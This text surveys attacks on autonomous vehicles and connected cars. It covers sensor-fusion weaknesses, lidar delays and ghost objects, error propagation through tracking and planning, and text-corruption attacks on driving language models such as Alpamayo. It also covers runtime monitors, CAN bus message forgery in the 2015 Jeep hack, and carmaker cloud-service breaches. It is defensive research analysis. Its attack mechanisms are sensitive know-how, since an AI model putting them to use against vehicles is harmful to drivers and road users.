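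Such errors are unsurprising given the geometry. If a car drives at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle that is now 10 metres away, lidar data from one second ago puts that vehicle at 20 metres. The network then combines camera features of the vehicle at 10 metres with lidar features of it at 20 metres, even though each sensor's data was accurate when it was recorded.

An attacker could cause a delay by overloading the perception software. Many detectors first propose many possible objects and then sort through them, so input that produces far more proposals than usual takes longer to process. Zhang and colleagues cite attacks on camera and lidar software that caused delays of more than 8 seconds in some cases. Causing a delay requires less accuracy than creating a ghost object, because the attacker does not have to imitate an object or place anything precisely.

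But the experiment shows a weakness in the detector, not a complete attack. The researchers shifted the data themselves and presented one example scene, without measuring how often the detector missed vehicles. BEVFusion is also more sensitive to late lidar data than other models. Most importantly, a delay of a full second should be easy to detect if the car timestamps each measurement. The software could then discard the old lidar data and slow down, or correct for the car's movement since the measurement. Smaller delays are harder to reject because sensors normally run slightly out of sync, but these delays also shift objects less.

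### Attacks on several sensors at once

Attackers sometimes have to fool several sensors, and the question is how much harder this makes the attack. Xie and colleagues used the driving simulator CARLA to test bird's-eye-view detectors with more than a hundred simulated vehicles and pedestrians. To fool the camera, they put a calculated pattern on each target, for example on the back of a car. To fool the lidar, they put an object with a calculated shape on top of the target.

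| Detector | Attack | mAP for cars | mAP for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only (BEVDet) | None | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Camera only (BEVDet) | Camera | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Camera and lidar (DAL) | Camera | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Camera and lidar (DAL) | Camera and lidar | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Adding lidar helped against the camera attack. The attack reduced the camera-only detector's score to zero, but the fused detector still scored almost as well as the camera-only detector did without an attack. A later attack on both sensors made the fused detector fail completely.

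This is good evidence that fusion can stop an attack on one sensor, but weaker evidence that an attacker needs to fool both sensors. Xie and colleagues do not report an attack on the lidar alone, which might have been enough to defeat the fused detector. They also give no score for that detector without an attack, so it is unclear how much the camera attack lowered its score. All the scores are low, even those measured without an attack, which suggests that the detectors did not work well on simulated scenes.

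In this case the extra effort was small, because the attacker only had to add an object to the pattern and both can travel on the same vehicle. The researchers also connected a detector to a simple planner that accelerated to 16 metres per second unless the detector reported an obstacle within 20 metres. When a car ahead carried the pattern and object at half that speed, the following car did not detect it and drove into it.

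Keeping the network secret gave limited protection. The researchers gave BEVFormer camera images designed to mislead a model with a substantially different design. BEVFormer's score for cars fell from 0.24 to 0.07, and its score for pedestrians fell from 0.13 to 0.03. However, the researchers transferred only the camera attack.

Signal attacks on two sensors are much harder. Khan and colleagues propose creating a phantom pedestrian by projecting an infrared pattern into the camera while sending false echoes to the lidar. The phantom has to appear in the same place to both sensors. The attacker needs a clear view of the car, must know at least roughly how its camera and lidar are positioned, and must align the signals to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 60 km/h, a car travels 83 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, more than the width of a person.

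The researchers simulated this system's intended result instead of building the system. They inserted a picture of a real pedestrian into recorded images and added a cluster of points with a pedestrian's typical density at the same place. The detector reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car further away.

At most, the result supports the claim that a detector would accept false data if an attacker could produce it perfectly in both sensors. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that dust and sunlight weaken the projection, that too much light can saturate the camera, and that car cameras have filters that block most infrared light. They show one representative result and do not report a success rate.

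The detector may also not have been a fusion model. The researchers call it one, but they used PointPillars, which they list elsewhere in the paper as a lidar detector. The standard version does not use camera images. If they used that version, the inserted picture made no difference, and the test shows only that a lidar detector recognises a good copy of a pedestrian's points, which is not evidence about fusion.

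### Where fusion has helped

Benchmarks provide broader evidence because they compare many detectors under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite two in which fusion was more robust than a single sensor when only one sensor was under attack. *Unity is Strength?* (2024), by Jin, Lu and colleagues, tested fused detectors against physical sensor attacks. The other, a 2023 study by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, examined bird's-eye-view detectors. The result of the camera-only attack on DAL is consistent with these findings.

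These results are compatible with the successful attacks because the benchmarks mainly test attacks that ignore fusion and target one sensor, while the frustum attack and the object by Cao, Wang and colleagues were designed to defeat fusion. Fusion therefore makes attacks harder, but how much harder depends on the attacker. It protects well against a simple laser spoofer whose false points contradict a clear camera image, but offers little protection against a shape that misleads both detectors.

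Some researchers have tried to replace such comparisons with guarantees. *MMCert* (2024) and *COMMIT* (2025) offer methods for proving that a fused model's output stays correct as long as an attacker's changes remain within defined limits. Such a proof also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet, but only within those limits, which an attacker on the road can exceed.

The effect of sensor fusion on most known attacks is unknown. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 59 attacks on object detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only 4 against a system with sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues list seven fusion studies, five on object detection and two on localisation.

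The high success rates in lidar and radar studies therefore usually describe a detector that has only lidar or only radar data. An attack that always hides a pedestrian from the lidar may never hide the pedestrian from a car that also has a working camera. But some of the other 55 attacks may work unchanged against fusion, especially if the fused detector relies mostly on the sensor under attack.

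The gap exists partly because, as Khan and colleagues note, a physical test on several sensors needs more equipment, precise synchronisation and knowledge of several fields. Commercial fusion software is also secret, and common simulators do not model laser interference or sensor saturation realistically. But a researcher with an attack on one sensor can at least add its effect to recorded data from several sensors and run an open-source fused detector on the result, as Zhou and colleagues did. This would identify attacks that fusion already stops, though it would not show that an attack works on the road.

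### Checking sensors against one another

Ordinary fusion is meant to produce the best single answer from all the data, while a consistency check tests whether the sensor readings differ more than they should. Xie and colleagues suggest projecting lidar points onto the camera image and comparing them with the objects that the camera detects. Large differences could indicate an attack or a fault.

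Such a check could expose several attacks from the earlier sections. A film that turns a lidar's view by 20 degrees would shift the lidar's boxes away from the camera's across the whole scene. A ghost car that exists only in the lidar data would have no matching object in the camera image. Radar can also check movement, because if a lidar detection gets 1 metre closer every tenth of a second, the radar should measure a closing speed of 10 metres per second in the same direction.

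Late fusion makes these comparisons easier because each sensor already has its own list of objects. An early-fusion network outputs only a combined list, which doesn't show whether the camera and lidar agreed. To compare them, the designer would also have to run a separate detector for each sensor, which takes more computing power.

The check also has to allow for sensors that disagree when there is no attack. A lidar may miss a black car or a glass door, a camera may miss a person in the dark, and sensors in different positions have different blind spots. If the car compared its sensors 10 times a second and they disagreed without an attack in only 0.1% of comparisons, it would still raise 36 false alarms an hour. The car can wait until a disagreement lasts for several frames, but at 60 km/h a half-second wait means it travels more than 8 metres before responding.

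Zhou and colleagues recommend that the software continuously estimate how reliable each sensor is and adjust its weight accordingly. This would work well for blurred images, since the software can measure blur without knowing its cause. If a sensor becomes too unreliable, the car should switch to a safe way of driving that uses the other sensors. The two detectors in their study would need a different design to do this, because radar currently contributes too little to take over from the camera.

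A disagreement between sensors does not by itself show which one is wrong. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar does not, an attacker may have hidden a real person from the lidar or shown the camera a picture of a person. The cautious response in either case is to slow down, even though this lets an attacker delay the car.

Consistency checks are least useful against attacks that make the sensors agree. The false points in a frustum attack fit the camera image, and an object that is invisible to both camera and lidar produces no disagreement. Zhang and colleagues describe methods that check over time whether an object moves smoothly and in a physically possible way. These may help in some cases, because a false car inside a frustum may jump 10 metres closer when the attack begins. They can't help with an object that the software has never detected, because there is no movement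 to check. Another vehicle that sees the object from a different angle might detect it and send a warning, but the car would then have to give a radio message priority over all its own sensors.

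## How a sensor error becomes a dangerous manoeuvre

Most of the experiments described so far measure whether an attack makes one component give a wrong output, such as a lidar detector missing a pedestrian. Such an error may not change how the vehicle moves, which is called an end-to-end effect. If a detector misses the car ahead in one scan out of ten, the vehicle will usually drive as before.

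*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction between a model-level attack, which makes a neural network give a wrong answer, and a system-level attack, which makes the vehicle violate a functional or safety requirement. The database search returned 9,748 papers, but only 21 met the criteria, which included a reported failure of the whole system. Of these, 13 attacked perception, 7 attacked driving systems built as one network, and 1 attacked prediction and planning. Most used simulators. The criteria also excluded attacks on software other than neural networks, such as the Kalman filter that FusionRipper exploits, so the real number of vehicle-level studies is higher. Even so, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that 74.6% of the works they surveyed in *SoK: On the Semantic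 AI Security in Autonomous Driving* tested only components.

### Attacked stop signs that a car still obeyed

The clearest comparison of component-level and vehicle-level results comes from attacks on cameras, but the same reasoning applies to other sensors. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed full-size stop signs with patterns that earlier researchers had designed to hide the signs from image detectors. They filmed the signs from a normal driving position, 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often each detector missed them. They then drove a simulated car whose detector missed the sign at the measured rates. The car's software also included a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and standard controllers.

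In tests of five attack-detector pairs, the detectors missed the sign in 5% to 71% of frames, averaged over all distances. The simulated car still stopped in time in every run, at 40, 48 and 56 km/h.

The 71% average overstates the attack's effect because it counts distances beyond 20 metres as successes, even though the detector, YOLO v2, could not recognise an unaltered sign that far away. The study's detection rates imply that the detector would have missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time.

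Other attacks failed because they worked at the wrong distance. At 48 km/h, the car needed about 15 metres to stop. One pattern hid the sign from YOLO v3 in 62% of frames at 20 to 25 metres, but in only 10% at 15 to 20 metres. The car's tracker had registered the sign by the time the car had to brake.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work best between the point where a detector first recognises the sign and the point where the car must brake. The table compares the original and redesigned patterns, with a dash where the study gives no result.

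| Detector | Sign missed at the distances that matter | Ran the sign at 40 km/h | Ran the sign at 48 km/h | Ran the sign at 56 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 33% → 85% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| YOLO v3 | 34% → 66% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| YOLO v5 | 27% → 57% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

Each violation rate comes from only ten runs, but the rates differ greatly. The original patterns failed because their designers had ignored braking distance, not because the car was immune to such attacks.

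The 0% results also depended on hard braking. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, the car needed about 36 metres to stop from 56 km/h instead of 20. It therefore had to recognise the sign earlier, when it appeared smaller in the image. With the weaker braking, an original pattern made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware.AI's.

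Some component attacks also work on the whole vehicle. In the same study, an existing T-shirt pattern that hides pedestrians caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, before any redesign. A component success rate is therefore a poor guide to danger unless it is reported with the distance at which the component failed and what the vehicle had to do there.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

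Zhang and colleagues developed the System Error Propagation Graph to trace errors through the whole vehicle. It has three kinds of node. Attack nodes mark where the attacker interferes, for example by sending false laser pulses. Error nodes are wrong values inside the software, such as a ghost object or a false position. Impact nodes are physical results, such as a collision or hard braking. Arrows connect the nodes, and each arrow can have a condition. For example, a ghost in the lidar data reaches the fused list of objects only if lidar dominates the fusion.

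Each node also has attributes that help determine whether the error can spread further. Precision is how well the attacker controls the error. Continuity is how long the error lasts. It is low if the error affects a single frame, medium if it affects several frames but not reliably, and high if it affects every frame. Distance is how far the false or missing object is from the victim vehicle. The object may be close enough to require an immediate response, near enough to matter soon, or too far away to matter.

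Other attributes record whether the error is larger than ordinary faults, whether the victim is moving, and whether the error changes over time.

Rules connect the attributes. An attack that works in fewer than 90% of frames can have at most medium continuity, unless a tracker preserves the error between frames, which can raise continuity to high. An error can cause hard braking or a collision only if its distance is classed as close.

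Two experts independently drew a graph for each attack and then resolved their differences. Zhang and colleagues also asked 15 researchers to review graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on every aspect, but only 53% were satisfied with how the graphs represented uncertainty. Because the graphs contain no probabilities, they can show the step at which an attack is likely to fail, but not how often it will fail there.

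### A near ghost and a distant one

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the graph with a lidar attack that creates a ghost car to trigger braking. In the simple version, the ghost appears directly in front of the victim. The detector reports it, fusion accepts it, and the planner brakes. The attack's weakness is that a ghost so close to a modern lidar is hard to create.

In the other version, the ghost is further away and moves. The attacker shifts the false points a little with each scan, so the tracker registers a moving vehicle and estimates its speed. The predictor then extends this movement into the future.

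Suppose the victim is driving at 10 metres per second and a ghost 40 metres ahead seems to approach in the same lane at the same speed. The gap closes at 20 metres per second, so the predictor forecasts a collision in 2 seconds and the planner has to brake at once. A sparse cluster of false points can pass for a car at 40 metres, so the attacker can cause this reaction without faking a nearby obstacle, which would not be possible with the laser.

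Zhang and colleagues consider the moving ghost, which avoids the distance problem, achievable with existing spoofing techniques, but they did not test it. Their own findings suggest it would be difficult, because attacks that work through tracking and prediction need high precision and continuity. A ghost that jumps between scans will not produce a steady track. They cite an experiment in which falsifying a prediction over six frames was much harder than over one. Lidars with random pulse timing make it even harder to place the points accurately.

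### What stops an error

Trackers stop many errors because they expect detectors to make mistakes. With Apollo's settings in the stop-sign study, the tracker accepted an object after detecting it in 4 consecutive frames and deleted it after missing it in 6. An attacker who wants to erase a tracked object therefore needs an unbroken run of misses. If the misses are independent,

chance that the next R frames all miss the object = p^R

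where p is the share of frames in which the attack works. An attack that works in 90% of frames has a 53% chance of causing 6 misses in a row. Another tracker in the study waited for 40 misses, which lowers the chance to 1.5%. Even at 98% per frame, the chance of 40 consecutive misses is only 45%. This helps explain why Shen, Wang and colleagues report that a 98% success rate against a detector may not affect tracking. But an attacker who can keep trying as the car approaches gets more than one chance, and real misses tend to come in runs.

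Some ordinary engineering decisions protect against attacks even though nobody made them for security. In one attack that Zhang and colleagues review, researchers placed objects around a parked car to disturb its position in the lidar data. The predictor treated the small shifts as movement, and the victim vehicle braked hard to give way to the parked car. Apollo smooths an object's path before predicting its movement, and may skip the prediction if the object is too slow. According to Zhang and colleagues, it would not predict any movement for the parked car, so the attack should fail.

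Earlier studies attacked a neural predictor that Apollo uses only when the other vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Otherwise, Apollo mostly assumes that vehicles follow their lanes. An attack on the predictor may therefore work in a test that always uses it but have no effect on a marked road. However, an attacker who knows the rule can wait for an unmarked junction. Zhang and colleagues base both conclusions on how Apollo works and do not report trying the attacks on it.

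The traffic scene can also keep a sensor error from becoming dangerous. Failing to detect an obstacle directly ahead can cause a collision, but a missed stop sign may not matter if the car's map contains the sign. A late detection matters only if the vehicles are closing so fast that the delay leaves too little distance to brake. Such indirect attacks need a suitable scene, which the attacker must either arrange or wait for.

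### What enlarges an error

Tracking and prediction can also make an error worse by carrying it forward in time. Zhang and colleagues showed this in two experiments on the nuScenes recordings. They added a tracker, AB3DMOT, and a neural predictor, Trajectron++, to the camera-lidar detector from their lidar delay test.

In one experiment, a nearby car's label was changed to "motorcycle". The tracker handles each type of object separately, so it started a new track and stopped updating the car's existing one. After half a second, it deleted the old track and with it the record of how the car had been moving. The new track was still too short for the predictor to use, so the system had no forecast of the car's motion.

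An attacker who switches an object's label doesn't have to hide or move the object. Apollo and Autoware may also be vulnerable, because both adjust tracker settings by object type and are less likely to match a detection to a track of another type. The vehicle still appeared in the detector's output, however, so a car that keeps its distance from anything ahead might still respond correctly. The attack matters more when the decision depends on a forecast, for example when another car is about to cross the victim's path.

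The other experiment falsified the victim's own position by less than a metre. A car measures where other vehicles are relative to itself and then places them on the map:

position on map = own position + relative position

An autonomous car uses its own estimated position and heading to calculate where other objects are, so any error in its position is added to theirs. A constant error of 80 centimetres can make a car in the middle of the next lane seem to be crossing the line. A changing error also makes objects seem to move. If the position estimate shifts by 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second, every object, even a parked car, seems to gain 2 metres per second in that direction.

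In the experiment, the predictor wrongly forecast that another vehicle would accelerate towards the victim, although the detector and tracker were working correctly. A lane check such as LD3 could miss an error this small.

Both experiments show that the mechanism exists, but they don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Zhang and colleagues changed the data directly and presented individual cases. No planner or vehicle responded to the false output. GPS spoofing is rarely precise enough to produce such a small error on purpose.

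A wrong position can mislead perception too. *SoK: Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles from a Systematic View* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes cars that use their position to decide which part of the camera image to search for a traffic light. If the position is false, the car may obey the wrong light. Errors can also go round the control loop more than once. For example, false IMU data can trigger unnecessary motion compensation, which blurs the camera image and causes a wrong detection. Xu and colleagues identified 103 ways in which spoofed sensor data could change a vehicle's actions. Earlier work had demonstrated only 26 of them.

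### Exploiting a cautious planner

An attacker can also exploit the planner's rules without falsifying any measurement. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Wan and others, who searched planning software for cases where an ordinary object makes a vehicle brake or detour unnecessarily. The perception software reports the object correctly, so checking the sensors against one another would not reveal the attack.

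Zhang and colleagues propose combining this weakness with sensor spoofing. If a planner stops for an object beside the road, an attacker could put a ghost there instead of in the lane. They also suggest that a series of ghosts and false predictions could hold a vehicle at a junction indefinitely. They have not tested either idea.

Another method is to drive a real car along a path calculated to mislead the victim's predictor. The victim measures the path correctly but wrongly predicts where the car will go next. The attacker has to reproduce the calculated path accurately in traffic, and most studies show success only in isolated frames. A planner that leaves more room for unexpected movements would be less vulnerable to this attack, but easier to stop with harmless objects.

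### Driving systems built as one network

Like Zhang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues exclude driving systems that consist of one network. Their reason in 2023 was that such systems were mostly academic and not ready for commercial use. That reason is now weaker. Nvidia, for example, has released the Alpamayo models, which take images and text as input and output written reasoning and a path for the car.

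*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) attacked Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 by corrupting only the text, not the images. It used random capitals, scrambled words and character errors that kept the text's meaning. In closed-loop simulation, where each action changes what the model receives next, the attack shifted the car's path in 72% of runs with Alpamayo 1 and 48% with Alpamayo 1.5. These percentages count runs in which the car strayed further from the reference path than it did without the attack, by more than a set threshold and for a sustained period, whether or not it crashed.

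The models were less vulnerable in tests of single predictions from recorded data. The attack shifted the path in 34% of cases for Alpamayo 1 and 12% for Alpamayo 1.5, even though the attacker could try many corrupted texts and keep the best. In the closed-loop test, the attacker used one random corruption at each step. The two tests measure deviation differently, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Still, small errors seem to have built up as the car drove, instead of disappearing before they reached the wheels, as they did with the original stop-sign patterns.

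The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to their driving. Sometimes the reasoning changed a great deal while the path hardly moved, and sometimes the reverse happened. A monitor that checks only the reasoning could therefore miss a dangerous path. Simple cleaning of the input text, including spelling correction against a short word list, cut the success rate of attacks on the reasoning from 84% to 43%, but it would not stop an attack on the images.

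*Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested UniAD and VAD, driving systems that are each trained as a single network, in simulated traffic with vehicles that behave adversarially. Both did notably worse than in steady traffic, and in one case UniAD planned an evasive path but still collided. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) tests printed patterns on camera-only systems that combine vision and language models. None of these experiments falsifies lidar, radar or satellite data, so they provide little direct evidence about the attacks in the earlier sections.

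The way researchers score such tests can also hide the danger. *AD²* (2026), which attacks two publicly released driving networks, uses a common driving score:

driving score = percentage of route completed × penalties

Hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and running a red light multiplies it by 0.7. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 × 0.5 = 50, the same as a car that stops safely halfway and never moves again. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore records collisions, departures from the road and blocked vehicles separately, which distinguishes an attack that freezes a car from one that steers it off the road.

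Zhang and colleagues' analysis applies only partly to vehicles controlled by a single network. Continuity, distance and the vehicle's final movement matter in any design, but an analyst cannot assume that a single network has a separate tracker that ignores brief faults or a rule that bypasses a learned predictor. It may also lack an intermediate list of objects in which to look for the error. For such systems, closed-loop tests of the whole vehicle are the main source of evidence.

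### Monitors and recovery controllers

A runtime monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour while it drives. For example, it may raise an alarm if the planned path passes too close to an obstacle or if the vehicle does not move as commanded. Such a monitor can work against many kinds of attack because it doesn't need to recognise them. According to Zhang and colleagues, monitors of planning and control software work best against large or persistent deviations and may miss subtle ones. A monitor that relies on the attacked sensor is also subject to that sensor's errors, so it raises no alarm about a pedestrian hidden from the sensor.

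After an alarm, a recovery controller is meant to keep the vehicle under control without using the corrupted data. Most research on these controllers concerns drones and small ground robots. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024) show in *SpecGuard* that preventing an immediate crash is not enough. They told a drone to stay above 25 metres and then attacked its gyroscope. An earlier recovery method kept the drone in the air, but at 15 metres, where it might have hit a building or a tree. Under GPS spoofing, the same method let the drone leave its permitted area.

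SpecGuard uses records of the vehicle's earlier movement to estimate its present state, which limits the effect of the false readings. A neural network trained in simulation then chooses the control commands. During training, its reward increased with how well it kept to each limit, not just whether it did, so it learned to turn away before reaching an obstacle or boundary.

In tests with attacks on different sensors, SpecGuard recovered the vehicle in 92% of cases and avoided breaking any limit in 87.5%. Its recovery rate was about twice that of earlier methods and exceeded 90% on real vehicles. The version that took over only after an alarm recovered three times faster than the version always in control, but it depends on a separate system to detect the attack.

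These results do not transfer directly to cars. Dash and colleagues assume the attacker interferes with only one sensor, and exclude lidar and radar spoofing. A drone in open air also has more room for error than a car between two lanes of traffic.

### The safe stop and its abuse

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop or, for a drone, to land. Dash and colleagues point out that this can be unsafe, because a drone may land in a dangerous place or where the attacker can take it. A car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and tests of LD3 showed that a car can leave its lane if it steers by a false position while braking.

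Whether to stop depends on how the two dangers compare. Stopping is the better choice if

chance that continuing is unsafe > harm from stopping / harm from continuing

where the harm from continuing is the harm expected if it is indeed unsafe. If that harm is 20 times the harm of a stop on a quiet street, the car should stop as soon as the chance exceeds 5%. On a busy motorway, where a stop might do half as much harm as continuing, the threshold would be 50%.

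An attacker can exploit this caution. Crude jamming may be enough to set off the monitor's alarm and stop the car, whereas causing a collision by hiding an obstacle requires deceiving the car without setting off the alarm. The alarm is correct and the car responds as designed, but the attacker still succeeds in stopping it. Making the monitor more sensitive catches more hidden attacks but also makes it easier to force a stop.

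A designer can reduce the problem by giving the car more choices than driving on or stopping immediately. It could slow down and leave a larger gap while it checks whether its sensors still disagree, then pull off the road if its position estimate is still reliable. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating the risk of each traffic scene as the car drives, so that it can devote more of its defences to the dangerous ones. The same estimate could help the car choose where to stop. But an attacker could still repeat the interference each time the car tries to set off again.

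## Vehicle networks, remote services and shared messages

A sensor error has to pass through fusion, tracking and planning before it changes how a car moves. An attacker who can send messages on the car's internal network can skip these stages and send a command directly to the brakes or steering. The hard part is getting onto that network, usually through something that connects the car to the outside, such as its entertainment system, the owner's phone app or the carmaker's servers.

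### How control computers share the CAN bus

A modern car has dozens of control units, small computers that each run one system, such as the brakes, the engine or the door locks. Linking 30 units directly to one another would take 435 cables, so carmakers attach them to one shared pair of wires, the CAN bus. When one unit sends a message, all the others on the bus receive it.

Each message starts with an identifier, a number that shows what the message contains, such as wheel speed or a steering request from the parking system. Each unit acts on the messages it needs and ignores the rest. If two units start sending at once, the message with the lower number goes first, so engineers give the lowest numbers to the most urgent messages.

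The identifier in a CAN message describes the contents, and *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* points out that no field identifies or authenticates the source. A brake unit therefore cannot tell whether a request came from the collision-avoidance computer or from a hacked radio on the same wires. Engineers developed the format in the 1980s, when cars had no outside connections and an attacker would have needed physical access to the wiring.

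The effect of a false message depends on the unit that receives it. Automatic parking and lane keeping need a motor that turns the steering on command, and an attacker can send that motor the same commands. A car with purely mechanical steering cannot be steered by messages. In a driverless car, computers control all the steering and braking through such commands.

The real unit usually keeps sending its own messages, so the receiver gets two conflicting requests and may ignore both. An attacker may therefore try to silence the real unit first, and can use CAN's fault handling to do it. Each unit keeps an error count, adds 8 for each failed transmission, and disconnects when the count exceeds 255. This stops a faulty unit from disrupting the bus, but it also lets an attacker take a healthy unit offline by causing 32 failures in a row.

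### The 2015 Jeep demonstration

In 2010, teams at UC San Diego and the University of Washington used false CAN messages to stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics objected that anyone with access to the wiring could as easily cut a cable. A year later, the same teams broke into a car remotely through the radio's music player, Bluetooth and the telematics unit, which connects a car to the mobile network. They did not name the car or explain the attacks in detail. When researchers Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller later published detailed attacks on a Ford and a Toyota, carmakers again objected that the attacks had required physical access.

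Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, answered this objection with an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee. They compared the designs of many cars and chose this one for its many entry points, simple network and driver-assistance features. Its head unit, the computer behind the radio and touchscreen, was connected to both of the car's CAN buses, including the one for brakes and steering.

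The head unit ran a service that accepted connections over the Sprint mobile network, so the researchers could reach it from anywhere in the United States. Through this service they ran their own programs on the head unit's main chip, which let them track the car and control the radio, screen and air conditioning. The main chip could not send CAN messages because a second chip handled the connection to the buses, so the researchers used the main chip to load modified firmware (built-in software) onto the second chip. The second chip could then send any CAN message they chose.

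Some functions, such as the door locks and turn signals, responded to ordinary messages. The researchers used diagnostic messages, which mechanics send for testing, to stop the engine or disable the brakes. Most control units ignore such messages at speeds above about 5 to 10 miles per hour (8 to 16 km/h), so those attacks worked only at low speed.

Conflicting messages also made the attacks harder. In the researchers' earlier tests on a Toyota Prius, the brake unit had followed whichever request arrived more often. The Jeep's brake unit instead switched off collision prevention when requests conflicted. To steer the Jeep, the researchers put the real parking computer into diagnostic mode, which stopped its messages, and then sent their own. This method gave them full control of the steering only at low speeds.

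The public learned of the work through a test drive by a *Wired* journalist. Scientific American's *Recall Shows That a Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat* reports that the researchers cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch. The demonstration showed that a remote attacker could affect how a car moved, but not that they could steer it at motorway speed. The speed limit on steering isn't strong evidence of safety, because Valasek and Miller put little effort into the physical effects and thought an attacker might be able to forge the speed reading.

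Chrysler released a patch on July 16, 2015. Eight days later, Sprint blocked the relevant traffic on its network and Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. The block protected unpatched cars, although an attacker close to one could still reach it. CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes warnings about software flaws, noted that the cars' safety systems reduced the danger of such attacks but did not fully prevent them.

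### Protecting the internal network

The most direct defense against an attack like this is a gateway, a computer that separates the car's networks and forwards only permitted messages. In the Jeep, a gateway could have blocked steering commands sent from the head unit to the driving systems. But a gateway has to let some commands through. Remote unlocking, for example, works only if the telematics unit can send a message to the doors. Attackers can also target the gateway itself, since controlling it would let them change what it forwards.

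Message authentication lets a receiver check messages that don't identify their sender. The sending and receiving units share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a short code from the message and a counter. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. Because the counter changes each time, an attacker cannot simply replay an old message. An ordinary checksum does not prevent forgery, because anyone who knows the formula can calculate it. The Jeep's messages had a checksum, and Valasek and Miller worked out its formula from the car's firmware.

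A classic CAN message carries at most 8 bytes of data, so the code has to be short. For a code of n bits,

chance of guessing it = 1 / 2ⁿ

With a 24-bit authentication code, each guess has about a 1 in 17 million chance of being right. An attacker who made 100 guesses a second would need about 47 hours on average, and the receiver could raise an alarm long before that. The greater weakness is that authentication doesn't help if the attacker controls a unit that is meant to have the key, such as the parking computer.

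Intrusion detection looks for unusual traffic. Many CAN messages repeat at fixed intervals, so if one that should arrive every 10 milliseconds arrives every 5, a second device is probably sending it. But an attacker who has silenced the real unit can send messages at the same intervals, so the software also has to check whether the contents make sense, for example by flagging a parking manoeuvre at 100 km/h.

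The car then has to respond safely. Switching off collision prevention, as the Jeep did, is reasonable when a person can press the brake pedal. A driverless car that rejects all braking requests has nobody to brake for it, so it needs a separate, trusted way to stop.

Newer network standards can still have these problems. Georgia Tech's *Study Uncovers Security Weaknesses in Next-Generation Vehicle Technology* (2026) describes seven new flaws in CAN XL, a faster version of CAN intended for future driver-assistance systems. CAN XL's basic rules for sending messages and handling errors also kept every known weakness of the older versions. On commercial hardware in a test network, the researchers showed that an attacker who controls one unit could intercept and replace messages or take another unit offline. Several of these attacks were faster and harder to detect than similar ones on classic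 CAN.

The attacker must already control a unit inside the car, so the flaws make a break-in worse but do not provide a way in. CAN XL is not yet common in production vehicles. The researchers have proposed changes to the standard that would prevent several of the attacks.

### Phone apps and the maker's servers

When an owner taps "unlock" in a phone app, the request goes to the carmaker's server. The server checks the account and sends a command over the mobile network to the car's telematics unit, which passes it to the doors. An attacker who can make the server send that command can unlock the car without finding a flaw in it.

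According to Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker*, a notice about research at the University of Gothenburg, security flaws have moved from cars' own computers to apps and cloud services. McRae (2026), in *Your car’s smartest features are opening doors for hackers*, reports that these external services account for more than a third of the software vulnerabilities in connected cars, so most of the flaws are still elsewhere. This share also doesn't reflect severity, since a flaw that leaks a name counts as much as one that unlocks a million cars.

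The problem was already widespread in 2022, when researchers found flaws affecting 16 car brands. SecurityWeek reported that they could locate and unlock cars from five of the brands, and start or stop their engines, using only the vehicle identification number, which is usually visible through the windscreen.

In *Hacking Subaru*, Curry describes how he and Shubham Shah reset an employee's password on an internal Subaru website in November 2024 and bypassed the site's second login step. ThaiCERT (2025), Thailand's computer emergency team, reports that an attacker could then have found a customer's car from a name, email address or number plate.

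In 2025, the security researcher Eaton Zveare presented flaws in a US carmaker's platform for dealers. The platform was open only to invited users, but its registration system failed to check the invitations, according to CyberInsider's *Web Portal Flaws Allowed Hackers to Remotely Unlock Cars Across the U.S.*

Shah and Curry (2026) report in *Hacking Two Automakers* that they broke into the login servers of two unnamed carmakers in early 2026, which let them log in as any customer on the affected systems. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Default Admin Password Let Researchers Unlock and Start Cars* that a default administrator password contributed to the breach.

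In July 2026, the pair examined the systems of a carmaker whose SUV Shah owned. Shah (2026) writes in *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* that he studied the app's code to see which servers it contacted, then looked for other systems at the same internet domain and found an administration tool. iTnews' *Admin creds left in carmaker app opened doors to vehicles* reports that the researchers gained access starting from a single number plate.

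In the last case in the table, an audit by the security company Kaspersky gained deeper access to the car. IT-Online reports that the auditors found a contractor's login details on a server and used them to take full control of a carmaker's telematics system.

| Case | What the researchers could reach | Extent of the exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Subaru, 2024 | Travel history, customer data and remote commands | Cars and accounts in the US and Canada |
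| Dealer platform, 2025 | Customer data and door locks | Systems of more than 1,000 US dealers |
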